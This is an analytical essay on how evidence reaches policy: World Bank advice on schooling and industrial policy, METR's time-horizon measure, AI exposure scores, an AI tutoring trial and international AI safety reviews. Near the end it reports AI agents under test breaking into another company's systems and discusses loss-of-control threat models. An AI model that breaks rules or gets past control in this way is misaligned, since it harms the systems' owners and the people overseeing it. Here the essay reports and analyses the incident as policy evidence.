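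An institution that relies on its own earlier work can keep repeating a claim after the evidence has stopped supporting it. The 1995 paper stated that returns were clearly much higher for general secondary schools than for vocational ones, citing a 1987 review by Psacharopoulos. But in the seven countries for which his 1994 compilation had figures for both, the returns listed by Bennell average 14.8 percent for general schools and 15.3 percent for vocational ones. General schools were ahead by more than two percentage points in only two of the seven. Most such comparisons are also biased towards general schools, because those schools tend to attract abler pupils. Vocational education's share of the Bank's education lending had meanwhile fallen from about 28 percent in the late 1970s to little more than 5 percent in the early 1990s.

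An exact-looking number can also discourage further questions. The 24.3 percent return for African primary schools was an average of studies that often relied on guesses, and the World Bank gave no margin of error for its regional averages. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments at workshops held by the Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They found that policymakers paid too little attention to margins of error and changed their minds more after good news about a programme than after bad news.

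### How staff read evidence

*Biased policy professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri 2019) tested how people who prepare policy read evidence. According to a World Bank brief, the sample was 4,724 of the Bank's staff and 1,148 staff at DFID, then Britain's aid ministry. In one experiment, respondents interpreted a small table of numbers. Some were told that the table came from a skin cream trial, and others that it showed the effect of minimum wage laws on poverty.

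The task is harder than it looks because the raw counts can mislead. Suppose poverty fell in 220 of 300 districts with a minimum wage and in 105 of 125 districts without one. The first number is more than twice the second, but poverty fell in only 73 percent of the districts with the law and in 84 percent of those without it. A reader who likes minimum wages may stop at the first comparison, while a reader who dislikes them has a reason to work out the percentages. Few readers would feel strongly enough about a skin cream to prefer one answer over the other.

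Banuri and his co-authors found that staff were prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. Staff also chose differently depending on whether a result appeared as a gain or a loss. A working paper version by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri reports that discussion with colleagues might reduce some of these biases. But discussion might not help much if those colleagues all learned the same economics.

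Dercon (2016), in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins*, warned against concluding from these experiments that the organizations themselves are biased. Review can correct individual mistakes if the reviewers do not all make the same ones. The experiments also did not test anyone on rates of return to education, so they show only that honest, well-trained staff could have misread the education evidence.

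### The Bank's defence

The Bank published much of the criticism itself. Pritchett's paper on the missing growth appeared in its economics journal, and the experiments on its staff contributed to its *World Development Report* for 2015. Burnett and Patrinos answered Bennell in the academic journal that had printed his critique. The Deaton panel praised much of the research it read and called the Bank the intellectual leader among development agencies. It also thought the Bank spent too little of its administrative budget on research, at 2.5 percent.

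Bank researchers sometimes won disputes with lending staff. *The World Bank Group Reorganization* (Kandpal and Kenny, 2025) describes research that found high rates of teacher absence in India. The researchers came under pressure to suppress the finding because the Bank was considering a $500 million credit for primary education there, but they published it. However, Shantayanan Devarajan, a former acting chief economist, told Devex that the lending programme had at times prevailed over research findings (*Experts warn against downgrading World Bank chief economist role*).

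The Bank also had to set priorities. If its staff reopened every question for every loan, its advice would be inconsistent. Heyneman accepted that any organization needs a strategy people can understand. Bank policy papers need the approval of directors who represent all the member countries, which favours familiar positions. The Deaton panel defended the Bank's right to argue for its own policies.

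This justifies having a priority, but not overstating the evidence for it. The 1995 paper could have recommended primary schooling for reasons of fairness, told countries to check the returns for themselves, and reported how often the ranking did not hold. Criticism published in journals was little help to a finance minister who read only the Bank's official review.

The Bank's researchers may now have less freedom to disagree. In 2025 the Bank announced a reorganization that merges its research arm with units responsible for strategy and partnerships, according to *Setting the Stage* by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. Kandpal and Kenny, writing for the Center for Global Development, feared that this could end independent economic research at the Bank. They quoted its chief economist, Indermit Gill, as telling a conference that year that there was "no independent thinking in this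 institution".

### The task force on higher education

The Bank returned to higher education in 2000, this time with outside authors. It and UNESCO convened the Task Force on Higher Education, whose members included the South African university head Mamphela Ramphele, the former Harvard dean Henry Rosovsky, and Manmohan Singh, a former finance minister and later prime minister of India. According to Heyneman, no Bank staff helped draft the report.

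The task force argued that rate-of-return studies measure the value of educated people only by their higher earnings and the taxes they pay. These studies leave out university research and the effect of educated people on those around them. A graduate who becomes an excellent but poorly paid health official lowers the measured return to university, even if she saves many lives.

Psacharopoulos objected in 2004 that the report gave developing countries no specific advice. He again argued for putting primary schooling first and paying for university expansion with fees and loans. Rosovsky and David Bloom, a Harvard economist who had also worked on the report, replied that the apparent precision of the returns had crowded out other considerations.

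The task force was right that the calculation left out important benefits, but it did not measure them. Primary schooling has such benefits too, and Bloom and Rosovsky's own examples included the better food and health that educated women bring to their families. Counting these benefits might therefore raise the returns to both primary and higher education without changing which was higher. The objection was good enough to stop the Bank from ruling out universities on the basis of returns alone, but officials could not use it to decide how to divide the budget.

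### From enrolment to learning

Heyneman thought the task force freed the Bank from its dogma. The Bank then published several papers favourable to universities, and its 2011 strategy emphasized whole education systems, including preschools, adult literacy and company training. The strategy gave no level priority except early childhood. It never cited Psacharopoulos, whom the 1995 paper had cited nine times. The Bank held 69 consultation meetings on the strategy, but Heyneman complained that it still left open the obvious question of whether governments should keep moving money from higher to primary education.

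The *World Development Report* for 2018, the first in the series to concentrate on education, focused instead on what children were learning. According to Heyneman, it did not use manpower forecasts or rates of return to judge investments, and it did not rank the levels of schooling. It called for better information about learning, coalitions to support it, and school systems that could adapt. Kandpal and Kenny traced the emphasis on learning partly to the earlier research on absent teachers.

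Steven Klees, an education professor at the University of Maryland, read the report differently. In a 2017 critique for the Bretton Woods Project, he wrote that it still made primary and secondary schooling the priority. He and Heyneman could both be partly right if the Bank still preferred the earlier levels but no longer justified this by their returns. Klees also accused the Bank of picking research that suited it and of treating one study in one country as valid everywhere. If he was right, the Bank had changed its advice but was still misusing evidence as it had before.

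The new emphasis on learning made sense partly because the old emphasis on attendance had succeeded. Pritchett, in *A “London Consensus” on Basic Education in Developing Countries*, explains that a child's skills at fifteen depend on years in school multiplied by how much the child learns per year. Suppose children attend for nine of ten possible years and gain 10 points on a test each year. A tenth year would add 10 points, while raising the yearly gain from 10 points to 15 would add 45 over the nine years. When most children attended for only two or three years, more years of school offered much larger gains.

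### Why the advice changed

New evidence on returns doesn't explain why the Bank changed its advice on universities. Bennell's critique used figures the Bank already had, and in 2002 Psacharopoulos and Patrinos still reported that primary schooling had the highest social return. Most estimates that put university ahead came after the task force.

The Bank's new borrowers explain more of the change in its advice. The division chiefs protested after the Bank had begun lending to countries where primary schooling was already nearly universal, and they cited this directly. But those countries were already borrowing in 1995, and the protest still failed, so new borrowers don't fully explain the change.

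Heyneman believed that the Bank changed because it had lost credibility with education specialists. The Bank's choice of outsiders to write the 2000 report supports him. If it had only wanted advice that suited its new borrowers, it could have asked the division chiefs to write the report, but outsiders were more useful for winning back critics. The Bank may also have changed simply because Psacharopoulos, the strongest advocate of the old advice, left in 1998. The surviving accounts do not separate the effect of his departure from that of the lost credibility.

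Evidence probably mattered more in the later change of focus from enrolment to learning. By 2018 the Bank had international test scores, direct observations of teacher absence, and Pritchett's work on growth. Staff could also accept these findings without admitting that the earlier advice had been wrong, since children have to be in school before they can learn there.

### The 2026 reversal on industrial policy

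In March 2026, the Bank more openly reversed another long-standing position, its advice against industrial policy, which is government action to promote particular industries through measures such as subsidies, tariffs or industrial parks. The 1993 East Asian study that Wade had criticized concluded that promoting specific industries "holds little promise for other developing economies". Gill wrote in his foreword to the new report, *Industrial Policy for Development* (Fernandes and Reed, 2026), that the old advice "has the practical value of a floppy disk today".

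Fernandes and Reed attributed the reversal mainly to changes in the world. Governments had better-educated staff than in 1993, inflation was lower, and countries traded more, which made it easier to see whether a protected industry could compete. Demand for advice on industrial policy had also grown. In a recent survey, 80 percent of the Bank's country economists reported that governments wanted it, and all 183 countries whose plans the Bank examined were already targeting at least one industry.

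Fernandes and Reed also cited new research on South Korea's support for heavy industry in the 1970s. It found that the programme made the economy 3 percent larger each year in the long run, while the 1993 study had put the cost of the subsidies at 2.4 percent of national income in a single year. The programme was already over by 1993, so the finding suggests that the Bank had misjudged at least one important case at the time, and not only that the world had changed since.

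Atkinson (2026), in *World Bank, Where's Your Industrial Policy Mea Culpa?*, complained that the Bank had still not admitted its mistake. He thought the new support was grudging because Gill put the average gain from industrial policy at only 1 percent of national income and urged governments to get the basics right as well. The evidence may justify Gill's caution, and unlike the 2011 education strategy, he named the old advice and rejected it in public.

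In 1994 the economist Alice Amsden criticized the Bank's East Asian study for filtering other people's research through its own background papers. Fernandes and Reed also responded to this complaint about citations, quoting Amsden and listing the original sources in their notes.

The 2026 report carries the usual notice that its findings do not necessarily represent the Bank's views, and its authors work in the research department. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How the World Bank's Rethink on Industrial Policy Could Affect Energy Sector* argues that the rethink should be judged by whether the Bank now finances and advises countries differently. The Bank's lending to African universities had followed its stated education policy only loosely, so a new report is weak evidence of what loan officers will do.

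## How measurements of AI capability reach policy

In a press release of 4 August, the World Bank (2026) announced that 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. Researchers had scored how well AI could do the tasks that make up each occupation, and the Bank had converted those scores into shares of jobs, without counting jobs actually lost. As with returns to schooling, the announcement left out much of the uncertainty in the calculation.

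### The time horizon

METR, a research group in California, publishes the best-known measure of progress in AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as guessing which of four files holds a password. Others took eight hours or more, such as making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.
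2. Skilled people attempted the tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks its staff estimated the time themselves.
3. Thirteen AI models tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task, then found the length at which the chance was 50 percent.

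The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in March 2025, h was 59 minutes, and the published results imply a β of about 1. On that curve, the model succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 20 percent of four-hour tasks and 11 percent of eight-hour tasks.

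The model with a one-hour time horizon failed at about half of hour-long tasks, and tasks had to be as short as 15 minutes for it to succeed 80 percent of the time. A minister who hears only the one-hour figure might suppose that the model can do an hour's work reliably.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with the roughly 8 hours expected if the original trend had continued.

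### What the hours measure

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, as Kwa and colleagues noted, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, confirmed this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's testers were consistently slower or faster than typical skilled people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

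The hours also depend on who does the work. When METR gave contractors some problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor an hour might therefore take an experienced employee 3 to 12 minutes. METR bases its horizons on the contractor's time, but a company deciding whether to replace the employee needs to know the employee's time.

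A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Difficulty rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

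The largest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make work messy, such as unclear goals or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Their longer tasks had 3.2 of these properties on average, and none had more than 8. The researchers thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional property lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, but models were improving about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

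The November update added tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures from companies' own research. By his calculation, the projected horizons at 80 percent success were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Because the comparison uses Naam's own projections rather than METR's measurements, it casts more doubt on extrapolating from METR's chart than on the chart itself.

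METR is also running short of tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

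### From the chart to official reports

The chart reached most readers without these details. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople reposting screenshots of it as evidence that AI may soon replace many office workers. A Google DeepMind engineer called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Newsroom America, summarizing another outlet's article, reported that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, when it showed one every seven.

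Official users have been more careful. An explainer for policy readers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that independent experts write for a group of governments. The 2026 edition said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. That figure used the 80 percent standard, a qualification that the public debate had mostly lost. At the time, the 50 percent horizon of the best models was several hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has adopted the same measure for its own tests of hacking skills, and reported in December 2025 that the length of task models could complete was doubling about every eight months.

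### AI exposure

An AI exposure score measures how much of a job's work AI could do or assist with. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published one of the most widely used sets of scores in 2024. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database. People and GPT-4 separately judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. In their main version, a task scores 1 if the model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software to do so, and 0 if it could not even with that software. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

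Suppose an insurance clerk has ten tasks. Three score 1, four score 0.5 and three score 0, so the clerk's exposure is the average, 0.5. The employer might never buy the software, or the clerks might handle twice as many claims, so this score doesn't mean that half of all clerks will lose their jobs.

*World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank's yearly flagship publication, explains such limits in a box. Exposure is not the same as use, and measures of exposure take no account of obstacles such as cost. They rely on fixed descriptions of today's tasks and on somebody's judgment of what AI can do, and they leave out any new work that AI creates.

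The six exposure measures in the box have correlations with one another of 0.55 to 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is weaker support for the measures than it seems, because researchers built most of them in similar ways. People and GPT-4 agreed closely about the same tasks, at 0.90, but both were guessing what AI could do. Similarly, several studies can all find a high return to primary schooling because they value a child's farm work at zero, even if the true return is lower.

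The International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in financial trouble and advises them on economic policy, brought the idea of jobs' exposure to AI to a wide audience in January 2024. Its staff used a measure by Edward Felten and colleagues, which matches uses of AI with the abilities each job requires, to estimate that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide were exposed. The share was 60 percent in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. The staff also judged that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit. The BBC's headline was that AI would "hit" 40 percent of jobs. The IMF used the figures to recommend stronger safety nets and retraining in rich countries, and better internet access and digital skills in poor ones.

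### How exposed jobs became jobs at risk

For its 2026 report, the World Bank used scores by Pawel Gmyrek, of the International Labour Organization, and colleagues that sort jobs into high, medium, and low or no exposure to AI. According to a chart note in the report, AI is more likely to automate the highly exposed jobs and to assist workers in jobs with medium exposure. The World Bank described the highly exposed jobs as "amenable to automation" in the main text, but as "at risk" in the press release.

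Each phrase is close to the one before, but a minister could reasonably read the last as a forecast of unemployment, which the scores were never designed to provide. The press release did also report that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries more productive. The Bank's main conclusion, that poorer countries have less to fear from automation for now, doesn't depend on the change of wording.

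The release went further beyond the report in its headline claim that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. The report contains no economic estimate anywhere near that. Economists often estimate AI's effect on growth by multiplying the share of work it affects by the saving on that work. If AI cuts costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 4 percent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.6 percent. From estimates of this kind, the Bank's staff calculated that AI could raise growth in emerging and developing economies in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in the most optimistic case. After ten years at the higher rate, these economies would be about 8 percent larger than without AI. Growth could be faster if poorer countries adopt AI more quickly than they do now. The release may have been referring to services such as medical screening,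 where a cheap tool could reach people who have no doctor.

### Exposure and actual jobs

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With other experts, they had judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated, and they used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9 percent, both in the United States and on average across 21 OECD countries. They used survey data on what individual workers do, because people with the same job title often do different things.

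Suppose an economy has 100 bookkeepers. Thirty only enter figures, and the other 70 also advise clients. An analyst who classifies the whole occupation as automatable counts 100 jobs at risk, while one who looks at what each worker does might count 30.

The larger estimate was more widely used, including by the World Bank. In its *World Development Report* for 2016, which drew on Frey and Osborne's work, the Bank wrote that two thirds of jobs in the developing world could be susceptible to automation from a technological standpoint, but that low wages and slow adoption would moderate the effect. In October 2016 the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told an audience in Washington that automation threatened 69 percent of jobs in India, 77 percent in China and as many as 85 percent in Ethiopia, figures that did not allow for low wages and slow adoption.

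The Bank's figure for developing countries therefore fell from two thirds to 4.5 percent in ten years. The two are not directly comparable, since the older one covered every kind of automation, including farm machinery and factory robots, and the newer one covers only generative AI. Neither was based on observed job losses. But a government that had planned its schools around the first figure would have received very different advice based on the second.

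Frey and Osborne's estimate is hard to test because they gave no firm date, suggesting only perhaps a decade or two. By 2024, American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013.

Newer exposure scores have been somewhat better at predicting where hiring would weaken. The World Bank's 2026 report describes a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employers in rich countries advertised fewer of the jobs that AI could most easily replace. In poorer countries the fall was much smaller and could have been due to chance. In South Asia, monthly advertisements for the most exposed white-collar jobs with ready substitutes fell by about 20 percent. But online advertisements miss most work in poor countries, much as the old African surveys missed farmers.

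Exposure has been a poor guide to how much people use AI. By the Bank's estimates, exposure is about three times higher in rich countries than in the poorest ones, but an internet user in a rich country is 36 times more likely to use ChatGPT. The Bank also found that the most exposed industries in developing countries increased their share of employment. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because most of the data, which cover 2012 to 2023, predate ChatGPT.

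### The Nigerian tutoring trial

The World Bank has better evidence on AI tutors because it tested one in Nigeria, using a lottery to assign places. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Nine public secondary schools in Benin City, all with computer labs, offered an after-school English programme to pupils who were typically 15. Of the 1,328 who volunteered, 657 won a place. They could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in 2024. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers began each session with a prepared prompt and kept the pupils on task.

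Pupils who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who did not, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The gain on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, was 0.31. The median gain from education programmes in poorer countries is about 0.10, so this was a good result for six weeks.

The trial had weaknesses. Only 64 percent of the lottery winners and 50 percent of the losers took the final test, although the gain remained positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this. When they left out the largest school, the overall gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The losers also got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room. De Simone and colleagues doubted that the extra time explained much of the gain, because tutoring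 in large groups usually achieves little, and they suggested a further trial to check. Some of the losers also attended sessions meant for the winners, which would have lowered the measured gain.

De Simone and colleagues converted the gain into years of schooling by comparing it with what pupils normally learn in a year. Their figures imply that an ordinary year of school in Nigeria adds only about 0.16 standard deviations. Dividing 0.24 by 0.16 gives 1.5 years, and dividing 0.31 by 0.16 gives about 2. The number of years is large partly because the pupils normally learn so little. If they normally learned twice as much in a year, the same gain would equal half as many years.

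The paper contains several other versions of the same result:

| Version of the result | Figure | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| English score | 0.24 standard deviations | None |
| Ordinary Nigerian schooling, from the English score | 1.5 years | A typical year's learning in Nigeria |
| Ordinary Nigerian schooling, from the whole test | 2 years | The same, applied to AI and digital skills too |
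| High-quality schooling, if the gain lasts one year | 0.3 years | How Nigerian schools compare with the best |
| High-quality schooling, if the gain lasts three years | 0.9 years | The same, and that the gain does not fade |
| Later pay | 14% higher | The value of test scores in Kenya |
| Benefits divided by costs | 161 to 260 | That the higher pay lasts for a 40-year career |

De Simone and colleagues had no Nigerian data for the pay figure, so they took it from Kenya, just as officials without a national study used to borrow a regional rate of return. They also estimated that a pupil who attended for a full school year would gain 2.23 standard deviations, which equals 14 years of schooling at their own conversion rate.

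They warned readers to use such figures for ranking programmes rather than as exact amounts, but the result was publicised without that warning. Before the paper came out, three of them had announced in a World Bank blog post, *From chalkboards to chatbots*, that the gain was equivalent to "nearly two years of typical learning in just six weeks". They used the figure that included AI and digital skills, though the programme was meant to teach English. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay then reported that pupils could make years' worth of academic progress in weeks. The Decoder, a German technology site, was more cautious and included a comment by Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, that the project was small and that the teachers had probably been crucial.

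Years of learning can be a poor measure for comparing programmes. In a similar trial in Ghana, pupils who used an AI maths tutor by text message gained 0.36 standard deviations, more than the Nigerian pupils did. The World Bank's 2026 report describes this as nearly one year of learning, half the figure for Nigeria. The larger gain was converted into fewer years because the subject, the country and the method of conversion were different. A minister choosing between the two programmes would do better to compare the test scores and the costs.

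### The study that MIT disavowed

Readers can find the Nigerian trial's flaws in the paper itself. A more serious failure began in November 2024, when an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The study described a large American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory, team by team in random order. Scientists with the tool reportedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. Two leading MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work in the press, and other researchers began discussing it before any journal had accepted it.

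In January 2025 a computer scientist told Acemoglu and Autor that he doubted the study, and they took the matter to MIT. In May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked that the paper be removed from the public server hosting it. MIT did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy.

The MIT study seemed to offer random assignment in a real workplace, which the early research on schooling lacked. But random assignment could not protect readers from bad data, and nobody outside could check the data because the company was anonymous. Bennell had been able to track down and check nearly all the African studies behind the Bank's averages, though it took him until 1995. The MIT study stood for only six months, and during that time readers had little to go on except the reputation of the people who praised it.

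### Forecasts that were too slow

People overstated what AI could do in these examples, but forecasts of its performance on tests have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition maths problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent of them by June 2022, but it solved 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI a 9 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with strong records gave it 2 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

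METR's own staff have been surprised as well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass about 40 hours. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours. Within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

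Her first forecast may prove more accurate than her second. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is near her original 24. But METR obtained that figure on new, harder tasks, while her revised guess was about the older kind, on which measurement was becoming difficult. The uncertainty range for the 12-hour estimate was 5 to 66 hours. A forecast for that year could be judged too low, too high or about right, depending on the tasks.

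Some people have also expected too much of AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. Progress was faster than in earlier years, but horizons did not reach that length. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Ten years later, the World Bank still describes a global shortage of radiologists.

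The forecasts that underestimated AI progress were mostly about tests with clear answers, while Hinton's was about a whole occupation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits this pattern. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train models by trial and error. It cautioned that other work might not have sped up as much.

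The official timetable may already be out of date, at least for programming. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected models to manage month-long software tasks, about 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the length of task that models can manage starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027.

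## How claims about AI risk reach policy

Researchers can check a claim about what an AI model can do by giving the model a task. To check a claim about risk, they would also need to know how people will use the model, how it will behave when nobody is testing it, and whether anyone could stop it in time. Governments therefore rely heavily on expert judgement, which reaches them through international reviews, numbers written into law, developers' safety reports and estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

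### The International AI Safety Report

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments asked for a shared scientific review of the most capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, leads the review. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026.

A team of just over 30 people wrote it, with guidance from more than 100 experts. Outside specialists read early drafts. Nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies then commented on a full draft, as did senior academics, charities and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers had the final say, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. The writers made no policy recommendations. The World Bank's 1995 education review, by contrast, had combined evidence and advice.

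Bengio and colleagues described the strength of the evidence in words instead of grading it on a formal scale, and marked citations to AI companies' own work with an asterisk. The table summarizes their assessment of five risks, based on research published before December 2025.

| Risk | Evidence | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Many documented cases | How common and how serious the harm is |
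| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developers' tests could not rule out that models would help novices | How far practical obstacles still stand in the way |
| Job losses | No overall effect in Denmark or the United States, but signs of weaker demand for some junior workers | Whether new jobs will replace those lost |
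| Loss of control | Laboratory experiments and theory | Whether the severe scenarios are plausible at all |

Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control impossible or extremely costly to regain. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. They reported both views without combining them into a single probability.

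### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts early on weak evidence may lock in a useless or harmful rule, but one that waits for stronger evidence may act too late to protect people. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

Waiting for more evidence is riskier because AI is advancing quickly. If the length of task that AI can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in the two years a government might take to pass a law. Deciding whether to wait is much easier when the harm is already well documented, as with scams. It is hardest for loss of control, where the best evidence comes from laboratories.

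In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to report every year, according to the United Nations. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) wrote that policymakers need evidence, but that by the time they have it, it might be too late to act. This version of the evidence dilemma leaves out the danger of acting too early.

The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. At the launch in July, however, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). As a political leader, he may reasonably give such advice, but a minister who heard only his speech would not know that Bengio and colleagues had also warned against acting too early.

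### What the UN panel added

The panel paid more attention to countries that use AI but do not build it. It noted that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking places, and that results can differ even among rich countries. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. An official in Kenya would have little reason to use either result as a forecast.

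The panel's agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because some of the same people worked on both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two of the panel's members were senior advisers to the report. The panel described its findings as a "broad consensus" and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the UN panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. He feared that laws based on this wording would make it harder to hold anyone responsible. The objection is fair to the definition but less fair to the rest of the panel's report, which explains that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and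 release.

The panel's first brief on a single topic covered an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developers or users intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. Bengio and colleagues had listed nearly the same three conditions in February, when they wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control.

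The two statements are easier to reconcile because they define loss of control differently. The panel's definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The February definition applies only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and people did stop the agents in this case. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break rules outside a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that they could permanently escape control. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

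### Compute thresholds

Some laws place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, known as a compute threshold. Developers can estimate the amount for a language model before training begins:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

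In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the American government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of its safety tests. No known model had used that many. GPT-4, then the leading model, had probably taken about 2 × 10^25. Two months later, negotiators on the European Union's AI Act agreed on a threshold of 10^25, which was low enough to include GPT-4. Llama 3.1 falls between the two thresholds.

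Both numbers were round figures near the size of the largest models of 2023, and nobody had shown that models become dangerous at either. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

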